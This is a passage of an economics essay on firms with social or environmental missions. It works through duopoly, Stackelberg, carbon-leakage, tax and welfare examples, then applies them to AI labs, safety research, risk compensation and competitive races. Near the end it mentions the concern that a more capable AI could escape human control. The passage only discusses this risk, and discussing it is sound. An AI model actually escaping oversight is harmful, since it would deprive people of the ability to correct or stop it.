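The second condition is uncomfortable because we would most want a mission to reduce emissions when damage rises steeply. Ouchida later summarized the finding as a "pollution-enhancing effect", without mentioning the conditions, in the final project report, *Policy Research on Environmental R&D and Competition Policy under Strategic CSR*.

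Lambertini and Tampieri get the opposite result for a monopolist with two products. What the firm learns from cleaning up one production line also helps with the other, so abatement is cheaper, and a stronger mission always reduces environmental damage. They also let the owners choose how strong a mission to adopt to maximize profit. Without a tax, the owners choose none, because a monopolist has no competitor to gain an advantage over. With a tax, they choose a positive one. The disagreement with Fukuda and Ouchida is thus mostly about how cheaply a firm can clean up. That cost varies by industry, and neither model can determine it.

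### Cleaning each unit instead

In all these models, abatement is *end-of-pipe*, meaning the firm removes a quantity of pollution after producing it. Iannucci and Tampieri give catalytic converters and smokestack filters as examples. Catalytic converters fit the formula poorly because every new car comes with one, so the amount of pollution removed grows with sales. A company that pays to remove a fixed tonnage of carbon dioxide from the air would fit better.

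The distinction matters because a catalytic converter lowers the harm done by the next unit, which weakens the firm's reason to limit sales. Suppose a one-time investment cuts the harm from each of the mission-driven firm's units from 6 dollars to 4. The firm's charge on itself for each unit falls from 3 dollars to 2, and its sales rise from 4.8 units to 5.6. Its total harm falls from 28.80 dollars to 22.40. Had sales stayed the same, harm would have fallen to 19.20 dollars, so the extra sales cancel a third of the reduction.

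The market as a whole loses less of the reduction in harm, because the rival, whose product is as dirty as before, sells 3.2 units instead of 3.6. Total harm falls from 50.40 dollars to 41.60, close to the 40.80 it would have reached if no one's sales had changed.

This help from a dirtier rival disappears if every firm has the mission and gets the cleaner technology. The table compares two firms whose β and α are both one half to two profit-maximizers, which sell 8 units however harmful the product is.

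| Harm per unit | Output of two mission-driven firms | Their total harm | Total harm of two profit-maximizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 3 | 54 | 144 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 67.5 | 120 |
| 12 | 6 | 72 | 96 |
| 9 | 7.5 | 67.5 | 72 |
| 6 | 9 | 54 | 48 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 31.5 | 24 |

When the product is very harmful, the mission-driven firms sell little of it. Cutting the harm per unit from 18 dollars to 12 doubles their output and raises total harm by a third. The harm per unit has to fall below 6 dollars, a cut of two thirds, before outsiders are better off than at the start. With straight-line demand, reducing the harm per unit raises total harm as long as concern about harm keeps output below half of what the firms would sell if the product were harmless. The profit-maximizers do far more damage at the top of the table, but any cut in their harm per unit reduces total harm by the same proportion, because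 their output doesn't depend on the harm.

The result doesn't depend on the investment being a one-time cost. If a device adds to the cost of every unit, the firm will install it only if the added cost is less than the value it places on the harm prevented. Any device it installs voluntarily therefore lowers the cost of a unit, counting harm, which gives the firm a reason to sell more. End-of-pipe abatement can also have this effect once it is cheap enough that the firm cleans up every unit it sells. In the duopoly, that happens when θ falls to about 0.6, and making cleaning cheaper still raises the firm's output.

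Companies' environmental promises differ in a similar way. A cap on total emissions forces a firm that wants to sell more to pay for more abatement, while a promise about emissions per unit does not limit its sales. *Noncooperative and Cooperative Environmental Corporate Social Responsibility* (2020) finds that per-unit promises are less likely to restrict competition. When firms compete by choosing quantities, no firm adopts a cap on its own, but an industry association that maximizes its members' joint profit does, because caps weaken competition. An industry may therefore want caps because they hold down output more reliably than per-unit promises.

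### Safer AI and bolder developers

Work that makes AI systems safer resembles the catalytic converter more than the fixed tonnage of carbon dioxide, since it lowers the risk of each system a developer releases. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model, built by Robert Trager and four co-authors, of how competing developers use such an improvement. In the model, a safety breakthrough makes a system of any given performance less risky, but developers can also use it to build a more capable system at the risk they accepted before. Competition pushes them to build the more capable system, and in some cases the whole gain in safety disappears. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests a possible real example. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, makes AI more reliable, and so may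 have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable and perhaps more dangerous models.

There are good reasons to think safety research can still reduce risk. Modeling Cooperation calls a net increase in risk highly unlikely in practice, because it requires restrictive assumptions. And if developers are already close to the highest performance they can reach at a tolerable cost, they can't convert extra safety into performance, so the risk falls. This is most likely for developers who care little about safety, like the profit-maximizers in the table, who pass on every improvement. The model does leave out the possibility that safety research itself makes higher performance attainable. In an illustrative race between three labs in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), making each lab devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, lowers the probability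 of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. A shared rule on how much computing power goes into making models more capable lowers it to 4%. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants took their opponent's earlier choices into account and were more inclined to develop unsafely when they were behind. That supports the assumption that competition drives risk-taking, but it doesn't show how much of a safety improvement developers would trade away.

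## When a rival fills the gap

A firm that sells less to protect outsiders from harm loses some of its customers to its rivals. In the duopoly above, the rival adds half a unit for every unit the mission-driven firm withdraws. *Displacement* is the amount by which rivals raise output when one firm withdraws a unit, or cut it when the firm adds one. If the rival's product is equally harmful, displacement halves the harm that a cut in output prevents. If the rival's product is much more harmful, the cut can leave outsiders worse off.

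Whether the firm takes this into account depends on which harm it counts. Suppose each of the firm's units does d dollars of harm and each of the rival's r units does e dollars. Under *own-harm counting*, the firm maximizes π − α·d·q. Under *total-harm counting*, it maximizes π − α·(d·q + e·r), which also counts harm from the rival's goods.

As before, the two lead to the same output if the firms choose at the same time and harm is proportional to output, because the firm takes r as given.

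In this example, μ is still 12, α is 1, β is 0, and each unit does 1 dollar of harm if the firm sells it and 3 dollars if the rival does. Two profit-maximizers would sell 4 units each and do 16 dollars of harm in total. If the firm counts harm, it sells 3.33 units, its rival sells 4.33, and total harm rises to 16.33 dollars. This happens even if the firm's managers want to reduce total harm.

### When the firm moves first

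Now suppose the firm chooses its output first, and the rival sees the choice and replies. Economists call this Stackelberg competition, with a leader and a follower. The leader knows that the follower will reply to q with (μ − q)/2, so it can work out the total harm in advance:

d·q + e·(μ − q)/2

Each unit the leader adds changes total harm by d − e/2, where d is the leader's harm per unit and e is the rival's. If e is more than twice d, the leader reduces total harm by selling more.

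The leader's profit is q·(μ − q)/2, which peaks at half the market. Its best output is therefore

counting total harm: q = μ/2 − α·(d − e/2)

counting own harm: q = μ/2 − α·d

In the example, the leader's choices work out as follows.

| What the leader does | Its output | Rival's output | Its own harm | Total harm | Its profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes profit | 6 | 3 | 6 | 15 | 18 |
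| Counts total harm | 6.5 | 2.75 | 6.5 | 14.75 | 17.88 |
| Counts only its own harm | 5 | 3.5 | 5 | 15.5 | 17.50 |
| Leaves the market | 0 | 6 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

The leader that counts only its own harm gives up 50 cents of profit and does $5 of harm instead of $6, but the rival does $1.50 more, so total harm rises by 50 cents. If the leader leaves the market, it does no harm itself, but total harm is the highest in the table. The leader that counts total harm does more harm itself than a profit-maximizer does, but it is the only one that makes outsiders better off.

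So a harm-internalizing firm can expand even if it places no value on consumers' gains. In the second row, total output rises from 9 units to 9.25, which benefits buyers, but β is zero, so their gain doesn't affect the firm's decision.

This makes a firm's motives even harder to infer from its sales. A leader that ignored harm and put a weight of about 0.11 on consumer surplus would also sell 6.5 units. If the rival's harm falls from 3 dollars a unit to 1, the leader that counts total harm cuts its output to 5.5 units, because displacing the rival now prevents too little harm to justify the extra output, while the leader that weights consumer surplus stays at 6.5.

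### More followers

With n followers, each extra unit the leader produces displaces n/(n + 1) of a unit of the followers' combined output. The leader therefore reduces total harm by expanding if the followers' harm per unit is more than (n + 1)/n times its own. The table keeps the leader's harm at 1 dollar a unit and each follower's at 3 dollars.

| Followers | Displacement | Threshold for e/d | Total harm, leader maximizes profit | Total harm, leader counts total harm | Total harm, leader counts own harm |
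|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 15.00 | 14.75 | 15.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 18.00 | 16.50 | 19.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 19.50 | 16.38 | 22.00 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 21.00 | 14.25 | 25.50 |

The profit-maximizing leader sells 6 units however many followers there are. With five followers, the leader that counts total harm sells more than that (10.5 units) and the one that counts only its own harm sells less (3 units), even though both put the same weight on a dollar of harm.

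The threshold falls toward 1 but never reaches it. If the rivals are only as harmful as the leader, a cut by the leader always reduces total harm, although with five followers the total falls by only a sixth of the leader's own reduction. The argument that someone else would do it anyway, which AI labs also make about building their technology, can therefore justify a smaller sacrifice, but it justifies expansion only if the someone else is more harmful.

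### How a firm gets to lead

Hamada's *A Duopoly of Strategic CSR Firms* gives some reason to let the mission-driven firm move first. When a firm that puts weight on consumer surplus competes with a profit-maximizer, the responsible firm leads in equilibrium. This result may not hold for a firm that puts weight on harm instead.

A firm can also commit to an objective instead of an output. *Strategic Leadership in Corporate Social Responsibility* (Albuquerque and Cabral, 2022) studies firms that first choose a mission and then compete according to it. In the example, suppose the owners count total harm and care nothing for buyers, and both firms choose outputs at the same time. The owners would like to sell 6.5 units, but managers who shared their objective would sell only 3.33. The owners do better to hire managers who ignore harm and put a weight of about 0.41 on consumer surplus. The rival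 expects such managers to sell a lot and cuts back to 2.75 units, just as it would for a leader.

Rivals have to believe the commitment. Albuquerque and Cabral point out that owners could undermine it by secretly renegotiating a manager's contract. They think a mission is easier to believe when it rests on who the investors and directors are. Their examples include the shoemaker Allbirds, which advertised a "sustainable" share offering and promised to maintain a minimum rating on environmental, social and governance measures.

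### Investors who count their footprint

Investors face the same choice between two ways of counting, and economists have studied theirs more closely. Oehmke and Opp (2024) distinguish two mandates for a responsible fund in *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*. A fund with a *narrow mandate* counts the harm done by the companies it owns, while one with an *impact mandate* counts harm relative to what would have happened had it not invested.

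In a simplified version of their model, a factory can earn 10 dollars with a dirty technology that does 8 dollars of harm, or 6 dollars with a clean one that does none. Ordinary investors have plenty of money and will finance the dirty version. A fund with a narrow mandate avoids responsibility for the harm by not investing, but the owner raises the money elsewhere and the factory still pollutes. A fund with an impact mandate takes the harm into account whether or not it invests. If it counts at least half of the harm, it will pay the owner the 4 dollars needed to switch.

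In this market, ordinary investors replace every dollar the fund withholds, so Oehmke and Opp find that a narrow mandate has no effect on production. In the duopoly, where the rival replaces only part of what the firm withdraws, a firm that counts only its own harm can do good or damage, depending on how harmful the rival is.

The impact mandate can also lead to an expansion of clean production. When a clean firm is short of capital, the fund has the most impact by financing more clean production than profit-seeking investors would. High-pollution industries can rank near the top of the fund's list because it ranks investments by how much pollution its money avoids. Financing a company that would have been clean anyway is a poor use of that money. The fund has to accept a financial loss, though, and Oehmke and Opp argue that its mandate should state how large a loss its investors will bear.

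Green and Roth (2025), in *The Allocation of Socially Responsible Capital*, study how investors compete to own socially valuable assets. They identify strategies that achieve more impact and higher returns than the most common forms of social investing. They also find that a firm can have more impact by becoming more profitable than by directly increasing its social value. According to Oehmke and Opp, funds without an explicit impact mandate bid against funds that have one in this model, which reduces both impact and profits.

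Real investors seem to count their footprint. In *The moral preferences of investors* (2025), Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues auctioned shares in invented companies to people online, for real money. Some companies gave part of their profits to charity, and others reduced payments due to charities. Participants bid as if each dollar given was worth 61 cents to them and each dollar taken cost them 61 cents, although the charity got the same amount whether or not they bought the share. In a second version, the money changed hands only if the participant bought. An investor who cared about consequences should have bid more in that version, but the bids hardly changed.

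Participants had to pass a quiz on these rules before bidding, so confusion is an unlikely explanation. Multiplying the stakes by five did not change the result. But the stakes were still small, and the participants came from online survey platforms. Those who had a degree and said they traded stocks online showed what Bonnefon and colleagues call "a tiny glimmer" of concern for impact.

If investors in general behave this way, a company that wants their money should improve its own record, whatever happens to the customers it turns away. The Stanford Social Innovation Review suggests a practical reason investors might prefer to count this way. They can match a portfolio to their values just by learning how a company behaves, but to have an impact they must get it to behave differently.

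Bonnefon and colleagues link concern for impact to consequentialism, the view that only the results of an action matter, and concern for one's own holdings to deontological ethics, the view that people should follow rules whatever the results. Counting one's own harm works well as a rule when everyone follows it. It does damage in the example because only the cleaner firm follows it. If both firms counted their own harm in full and set their output at the same time, total harm would fall from 16 dollars to 11.33. The dirtier firm would cut its output from 4 units to 2.33, while the cleaner one would sell slightly more than before.

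### What climate policy shows about displacement

The best-studied case of displacement is in climate policy. When a carbon price applies to only some of the firms in an industry, the others emit more, which offsets part of the reduction. The price raises a firm's cost per unit just as a self-imposed charge does, so the firms that pay it behave like firms that count their own harm.

Ritz (2009), in *Carbon leakage under incomplete environmental regulation*, defines the leakage rate as the increase in emissions outside the scheme divided by the reduction inside it. With straight-line demand, n outside firms replace n/(n + 1) of the lost output, however many firms are inside the scheme. This is the same fraction as in the example with n followers. Global emissions rise if the leakage rate exceeds 100%, which requires the outside firms to emit more per unit of output than the inside firms. In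 the example with one follower, the leader that counted only its own harm had a leakage rate of 150%.

A firm can lower the leakage rate by making its product cleaner as well as selling less. Suppose this leader also finds a free way to cut its harm per unit from 1 dollar to 80 cents. It then sells 5.2 units. Its own harm falls by 1.84 dollars and the rival's rises by 1.20, so leakage drops to about 65%. Total harm falls to 14.36 dollars, which is lower than when the leader counted total harm and expanded.

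Ritz estimates leakage of around 75% for cold-rolled sheet steel in the European Union's emissions trading scheme if steelmakers can reduce emissions only by producing less. Leakage is still around 25 to 30% or higher if they cut emissions per ton of steel by less than 20%. Earlier models of the Kyoto Protocol mostly put leakage between 5 and 40%. Ritz notes that much of this work assumes perfect competition, which is partly why it describes shifts between countries rather than between firms within an industry. He also cites a model by Babiker in which factories can relocate and leakage ranges from 50 to 130%.

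Fowlie's *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* (2009) simulated California's electricity market. A rule that exempted out-of-state producers achieved about a third of the emissions reductions of a rule covering all producers, at more than twice the cost per ton. Leakage accounts for only part of the shortfall, because the exempt producers also had no reason to cut their existing emissions. Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?* also states that leakage can offset or even reverse regulated firms' reductions.

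These numbers come from models and vary too much for a general rule. If displacement is a quarter, a rival has to be more than four times as harmful before expansion helps, compared with more than one and a third times if displacement is three quarters. Displacement can even be negative. In Ritz's example, a single outside firm has 40% of the market, buyers respond little to price, and the outside firm cuts a quarter of a unit for every unit the others cut. He considers such cases unusual.

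### When expanding to reduce harm backfires

The leader needs to be right about how much harm the rival does. Suppose it believes the rival does 3 dollars of harm a unit when the true figure is 1.50. It still sells 6.5 units, and total harm is 10.63 dollars, compared with 10.50 under a profit-maximizing leader. Managers can easily make this mistake because they usually know less about a competitor's product than about their own, and it is flattering to believe the competitor is the careless one.

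Each firm can believe that the other is more harmful. If each thinks the other is three times as harmful as itself and commits to selling 6.5 units, together they sell 13 units at a price one dollar below cost. If each unit actually does 1 dollar of harm, the total harm is 13 dollars, compared with 8 dollars if neither firm had a mission.

The extra units also have to replace the rival's sales, and units sold to new customers who would never have bought from the rival replace none. If the two products are only partial substitutes, so that a unit of one lowers the price of the other by 50 cents instead of a dollar, displacement falls to a quarter and the threshold rises to four. Expansion then adds harm in the example. Displacement also falls if the leader's sales make the product more popular. If each extra unit raises what everyone is willing to pay by a third of a dollar, the rival gives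 up only a third of a unit, and the leader's advantage in the example disappears.

The argument also assumes that the rival sells less when the leader sells more. A rival determined to keep its market share would instead expand along with the leader. If it kept selling half as much as the leader, it would sell 3.25 units when the leader sold 6.5, and total harm would be 16.25 dollars. Restraint is more effective against such a rival than it looks, because the rival also cuts its sales when the leader does.

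Imitation can also reduce harm if the rival copies the cleaner method. In Albuquerque and Cabral's main example, a clean technology is expensive for one firm to adopt alone but cheaper when both do, as with electric cars and charging stations. Neither firm wants to be the only adopter, but one that moves first may induce the other to follow. If the rival in the duopoly copied the leader's methods and its harm fell from 3 dollars a unit to 1, total harm would drop from 15 dollars to 9 with no change in output. That 6-dollar reduction is 24 times what the leader achieves by expanding.

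Finally, each unit the rival sells has to add to the harm, so that the rival does less harm when it sells less. Some harms don't work that way. If a fish farm keeps an invasive species, a few escaped fish may be enough to colonize a river. If a more careful farm takes some of its customers, the danger from the careless farm stays almost the same as long as it still has fish, and the careful farm adds whatever risk its own fish pose.

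## Which objective improves on the market outcome

A mission-driven firm can raise or lower its market's output, and either change can leave society better or worse off. One more unit is worth its price to the person who buys it, costs c to make, and does d dollars of harm. The payment cancels out because the seller receives what the buyer pays, so the unit adds to social welfare if its price exceeds c by more than d.

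In the baseline the margin is μ/(N + 1), or 4 dollars in the duopoly. If a unit does less than 4 dollars of harm, market power reduces sales by more than ignoring the harm increases them, so the firms should sell more. If it does more than 4 dollars of harm, they should sell less. At exactly 4 dollars the two effects cancel, and two firms that care only about profit happen to sell the right amount.

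A total output of Q units gives welfare of (μ − d)·Q − Q²/2, which is highest at Q = μ − d. The table shows welfare in the duopoly with μ = 12, where one firm has a mission and its rival maximizes profit.

| Weights of the mission-driven firm | d = 2 | d = 4 | d = 6 | d = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0, α = 0 (baseline) | 48 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| β = 1/2, α = 0 | 49.92 | 30.72 | 11.52 | −7.68 |
| β = 0, α = 1/2 | 47.28 | 31.78 | 17.50 | 4.44 |
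| β = 1/2, α = 1/2 | 49.68 | 31.68 | 15.12 | 0 |
| Best possible | 50 | 32 | 18 | 8 |

The benefit-valuing firm raises welfare when the product is fairly harmless, and the harm-internalizing firm does so when the product is dangerous. At 4 dollars of harm, every mission lowers welfare because the market already produces the right quantity.

A firm can also change output in the right direction but by too much. When each unit does 3 dollars of harm, output should rise a little, and a weight of one third on consumer surplus raises it by the right amount. With full weight on consumer surplus, welfare is 36, lower than the 40 with no mission.

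When each unit does 6 dollars of harm, a firm that counts all of it closes. Its rival becomes a monopolist and sells 6 units, which is the best total for such a product and gives the highest possible welfare, 18. When the harm is 8 dollars per unit, the best total is 4 units, but the mission-driven firm can't bring sales down that far because it already produces nothing.

### Where equal weights go wrong

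A firm can lower social welfare even if its managers count a dollar of gain to consumers and a dollar of harm to outsiders equally, and give both a small weight next to profit. By the tipping condition, the firm expands whenever d, the harm per unit, is below 8. Expansion raises welfare only when d is below 4, so the firm lowers welfare when d is between 4 and 8. With both weights at 0.1 and d at 6 dollars, the firm sells 4.14 units instead of 4, and welfare falls from 16 to 15.86.

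Under its mission, the firm values an extra unit in the baseline at 8 − d, because the mission leaves out the rival's 4-dollar loss from the lower price. With that loss included, the unit is worth only 4 − d to society.

The more rivals there are, the more the firm leaves out. With μ at 12, the two thresholds move apart as follows.

| Number of firms | Society wants more output if d is below | A firm with small equal weights expands if d is below |
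|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 11 | 1 | 11 |

A monopolist with equal weights always moves in the right direction, because it has no rivals whose losses it could overlook. In a market of eleven firms, a firm with the same weights moves in the wrong direction for almost any harm worth considering. These thresholds come from the algebra of the simple model, not from a published result.

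The firm can repair its objective in two ways. One is to weigh harm N times as heavily as consumer surplus, which in a duopoly means setting α to twice β. The other is to count its rivals' profits as well, by maximizing a mixture of its own profit and social welfare. With this mixture, the firm's first step away from the baseline is in the right direction whatever weight it puts on welfare.

The usual definition of welfare treats every dollar alike, but some people would count buyers' money and ignore rival shareholders' profits. On that view, society's threshold in the duopoly is also 8, so the firm with equal weights already has the right objective. The view is easier to defend when the buyers are poor patients and the shareholders are not poor. Anyone who rejects the usual definition has to say how much less a dollar of profit should count.

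Watanabe (2024), in *The effect of environmental corporate social responsibility on a dynamic polluting oligopoly*, studies a market where every firm has the repaired objective, maximizing a weighted sum of its own profit and social welfare, including rivals' profits. Pollution builds up and slowly fades, and the damage grows with the square of the accumulated stock. Watanabe's condition for profit-seeking firms to pollute too much amounts to the welfare test above, with d replaced by the discounted future damage from one unit.

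Firms that put some weight on welfare move pollution toward the best level whether the market produces too much or too little of it, unlike a firm that weights consumers and harm equally. In Watanabe's example with severe damage, two profit-seeking firms leave 148% more pollution than is best. A weight of 0.1 on welfare reduces the excess to 116%, by the paper's formula for firms that fix their plans in advance. In the example with mild damage, profit-seeking firms produce and pollute about 27% less than is best, and the same weight narrows the gap to 25%. The gap closes entirely only if every firm is fully committed to welfare.

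### When a regulator sets a tax

A government can also correct output with a tax. In a market with many small sellers, the best tax on each unit equals the harm it does, a rule named after the economist Arthur Pigou. A few sellers already produce less than many would, so the best tax on them is lower than the harm. In the duopoly with 6 dollars of harm per unit, a tax of 3 dollars per unit leads two profit-maximizers to produce the best total of 6 units. With 2 dollars of harm per unit, the government should instead pay them 3 dollars per unit to produce more.

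*Environmental Policy under Imperfect Competition* (Requate, 2005) surveys the theory of such taxes for markets ranging from monopoly to many sellers of slightly different products. Borsenberger and colleagues cite it for the point that no single adjustment to Pigou's rule suits every market with a few large firms.

A firm with a mission changes the best tax again. With 6 dollars of harm per unit, the simple model gives:

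| Weights of the mission-driven firm | Best tax per unit | Its output | Rival's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0, α = 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| β = 1/2, α = 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| β = 0, α = 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| β = 1/2, α = 1/2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Total output is 6 units and welfare is 18 in every row. If the regulator knows the firm's objective and can set any tax, the mission affects which firm makes the sales but not welfare. Before the tax, the firm with both concerns sold more than a profit-maximizer would, but the tax shrinks the market to the size at which the firm's two concerns cancel.

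A mission can lower welfare if the regulator sets a tax without knowing about it. Suppose the tax is 3 dollars, the right level for two profit-maximizers. Welfare falls from 18 to 17.28 if one of the firms actually values benefits with β at one half, and to 17.50 if it instead internalizes harm with α at one half.

Villena and Quinteros find the same ranking without assuming linear demand. When a firm competes with a profit-maximizing rival, the best tax is lowest if the firm is environmentally friendly and highest if it is consumer-friendly. If the firm has both concerns, the best tax can be higher or lower than for two profit-maximizers, depending on which concern is stronger. Under their general formulas, the best tax can exceed the harm when a firm is consumer-friendly, but in their simulations it only reaches the harm, and only when the firm gives consumers full weight.

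One proposal is for regulators to tax firms differently according to their motives, perhaps with the help of certified reports on social responsibility. But environmentally friendly firms would get the lowest rate, so every firm would have a reason to claim an environmental motive.

### Why the consumer-friendly firm can end up cleaner

The ranking of firms changes more surprisingly when they can also clean up their pollution. In Villena and Quinteros's preferred version, the tax is time-consistent, as in Fukuda and Ouchida's monopoly. Firms install abatement equipment first, then the regulator sets the tax, and firms choose output last. The model uses this order because equipment lasts for years, while firms can change output quickly.

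Once the equipment is in place, the regulator can only steer output. It wants more output until the margin equals the harm from one more unit of emissions. In the simulations, harm is half the square of total emissions, so the harm from one more unit equals total emissions. If the firms together remove Z units, the regulator sets the tax that makes

Q = (μ + Z) / 2

and emissions, which are Q − Z, come to (μ − Z)/2. A mission can therefore change total pollution only by changing how much the firms clean up. Each unit they remove lowers emissions by only half a unit, because the regulator then allows half a unit more output.

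The table applies Villena and Quinteros's formulas to a market size of 12, with a weight of one quarter on each concern the firm has.

| Type of mission-driven firm | Tax | Firm's abatement | Rival's abatement | Total emissions | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-maximizing | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 4.50 | 49.5 |
| Consumer-friendly | 1.18 | 2.38 | 1.36 | 4.13 | 51.2 |
| Environmentally friendly | 0.32 | 1.67 | 1.14 | 4.60 | 48.8 |
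| Both | 0.78 | 2.53 | 1.01 | 4.23 | 50.4 |

The consumer-friendly firm wants high output, and it knows the regulator will allow more output if the firm cleans up first. It also expects a high tax, which makes every unit of emissions it removes worth more. So it removes more pollution than the environmentally friendly firm.

The environmentally friendly firm cleans up 0.17 units more than a profit-maximizer would. But it also produces less, so the regulator sets a low tax, which gives the rival less reason to clean up. The rival's abatement falls by 0.36 units.

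Villena and Quinteros run their simulations with full weights, which makes the differences much larger but produces odd markets. When a firm gives consumers full weight, its rival sells nothing and earns only payments for removing pollution. When a firm gives the environment full weight, the tax becomes a payment for polluting, and the formula for the rival's abatement gives a negative number. Neither case arises at a weight of one quarter, and the ranking of emissions stays the same, so the result doesn't depend on these oddities. At that weight, the environmentally friendly firm raises emissions by about 2%, compared with 9% in the published simulation.

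The order of moves matters more. When the firms and the regulator choose at the same time, the environmentally friendly firm cuts damage to about half of what two profit-maximizers cause, and the consumer-friendly firm raises it. If both firms are environmentally friendly, output, abatement and damage are the same as with two profit-maximizers, because the regulator adjusts the tax to offset the weight the firms already give to damage.

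The warning that going green may not help the environment applies when a regulator keeps revising its tax in response to what firms have installed. A tax that a legislature fixes for ten years is closer to the case in which going green does help. Where there is no tax, as in the earlier tables, the regulator can't stop the consumer-friendly firm from selling too much of a harmful product.

### When responsibility backfires

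Borsenberger and colleagues take up the case without a regulator in their 2025 paper. They compare three motives for the second firm in a duopoly. A business-motivated firm cares about emissions only because buyers mildly dislike them. An environment-motivated firm subtracts a share of the social cost of emissions from its profit, 30% in the examples. A welfare-motivated firm maximizes social welfare. The first firm is always business-motivated. When each unit of emissions does one dollar of harm, the results are:

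| Motive of the second firm | Its output | Its emissions per unit | Total emissions | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 9.2 | 4.90 | 90.2 | 224.3 |
| Environment | 8.4 | 4.75 | 86.1 | 221.9 |
| Welfare | 15.4 | 4.50 | 106.9 | 235.7 |
| Best possible, both firms | 12.8 | 4.50 | 115.5 | 247.0 |

The environment-motivated firm lowers emissions by selling less, but this also lowers welfare. With two business-motivated firms, each unit sells for 9.20 dollars above cost and does 4.90 dollars of harm, so by the welfare test the market already sells too little. Selling less worsens that shortfall, which is a larger problem than the pollution. The outcome with the highest welfare has more pollution than that market because its output is much higher.

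The welfare-motivated firm does better because it treats the two problems separately, making each unit cleaner and selling many more units. But its rival cuts output to 7.6 units, so the cleaner firm produces too large a share of the total, and welfare stays well below its maximum.

Commitment can also drive a firm out of the market. In the paper's examples where harm grows with the square of emissions, the welfare-motivated firm leaves when damage is steep, and its business-motivated rival becomes a monopolist. When damage is twice that steep, the environment-motivated firm leaves too. The paper reports that welfare in the first case falls to 193.9, compared with 273.9 when both firms are business-motivated. It concludes that regulators may need to protect responsible firms, for example with production quotas on their profit-seeking rivals.

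The drop in welfare comes from an inconsistency in the paper. The firms respond to the full damage the paper defines, but the welfare figures subtract only a tenth of it. Subtracting all of it gives welfare of about −92 with two business-motivated firms and about 51 with the monopoly that remains after the committed firm leaves. Leaving was the right choice, as it was for the firm in the simple model that counted all 6 dollars of harm. A welfare-maximizing firm that takes its rival's output as given would be unlikely to leave if staying made society better off.

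A committed firm's exit can still do harm, for instance if a much dirtier rival expands to fill the gap, but the example doesn't show this. The proposal for quotas also deserves some caution because two of the paper's five authors work for La Poste, the French postal group. La Poste helped fund the research, and the paper names it as a mission-driven firm.

### When the firm has to break even

A committed firm may also struggle to cover its costs. In the 2026 paper by Borsenberger and colleagues, the welfare-motivated firm, which has to break even, earns $3.60 on each of 17.29 units, or $62.26 in total, before fixed costs. If its fixed cost is below that total, the firm can follow its mission freely and emits 4.50 units of pollution per unit of output, the best level for society.

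Above 62.26 dollars, it pollutes more per unit to save on production costs and sells less to raise its price. Let λ be the extra value it has to place on a dollar of its own profit in order to break even. It then lets emissions per unit rise until one more unit of emissions saves

(1 + 0.2·λ) / (1 + λ)

dollars in production cost. The 1 in the numerator is the harm to society in dollars, and 0.2 is the part of it that buyers notice and deduct from what they will pay. When λ is zero, the firm pollutes only if it saves at least a full dollar. As λ grows, the required saving falls toward 20 cents, the standard of a business-motivated firm.

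With a fixed cost of 80 dollars, λ is about 0.1. The firm's emissions per unit rise from 4.50 to 4.54, higher than they should be, but its output falls from 17.29 to 15.85 units. Because the firm sells less, total emissions in the market fall from 125.7 to 120.7.

The loss to society is small. Welfare is 128.19, and it would have been 128.39 if someone else had covered the shortfall and left the firm free to follow its mission. With two business-motivated firms and the same fixed costs, welfare would have been only 108.05. In this example, then, a firm can still pursue its mission under considerable financial pressure, up to a limit. A business-motivated firm in the same position would earn about 109 dollars before fixed costs, and as the fixed cost approaches that figure, the mission-driven firm has to behave more and more like a business-motivated one.

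In this market the margin is again larger than the harm, so output is already too low, and an emission tax lowers it further. With fixed costs of 62.26 dollars, a tax of 70 cents per unit of emissions lowers welfare from 163.9 to 148.2. A subsidy of 70 cents per unit of output raises welfare to 165.9, but also raises emissions slightly. If the government instead charges every firm 70 cents per unit of emissions and returns the money as a subsidy of 3.16 dollars per unit of output, welfare rises to 165.0 and total emissions fall from 125.7 to 122.0. The tax encourages cleaner production while the subsidy keeps output up, at no net cost to taxpayers.

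A subsidy for the committed firm alone does not change its output or emissions if the firm can already cover its costs. It was producing what it thought best for society, so the subsidy only adds to its profit. But when the fixed cost is 80 dollars, the same subsidy of 70 cents a unit lets the firm sell 16.84 units instead of 15.85 and cut its emissions per unit from 4.54 to 4.51.

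## From pollution to catastrophic risk

A car maker's output is the number of cars it makes. An AI lab's output could mean how fast its models become more capable, how widely it deploys them, or how many people use them. The simple model has a single output, q, and benefit and harm both rise with it, but with AI the benefit can depend on one kind of output and the harm on another.

Benefits grow mostly with use. A model that recognizes a rare disease helps nobody while only the lab's staff can run it, and it helps more patients as more doctors consult it. Everyday harms such as fraud and bad advice also grow with use, and the pollution model describes them fairly well. But many researchers also worry that a system more intelligent than people could escape human control. That risk depends mainly on how capable the most advanced system is. A second copy may add little to the danger, and the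 system could escape before the lab has sold it to anyone.

The risk of misuse depends on both how capable a model is and how widely it is used. The economist Charles Jones remarks in slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that nuclear weapons are manageable because they are so rare. Similarly, a model that can help design a deadly virus becomes more dangerous as more people get access to it, but only a fairly capable model can help at all.

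A lab can therefore expand one kind of output while holding back another. It might sell its current model to everyone who wants it, reserve the abilities most open to misuse for vetted customers, and postpone the next model. It would look like a benefit-valuing firm to someone who counted only its users and a harm-internalizing one to someone who watched only its research.

### A harm that destroys the benefits

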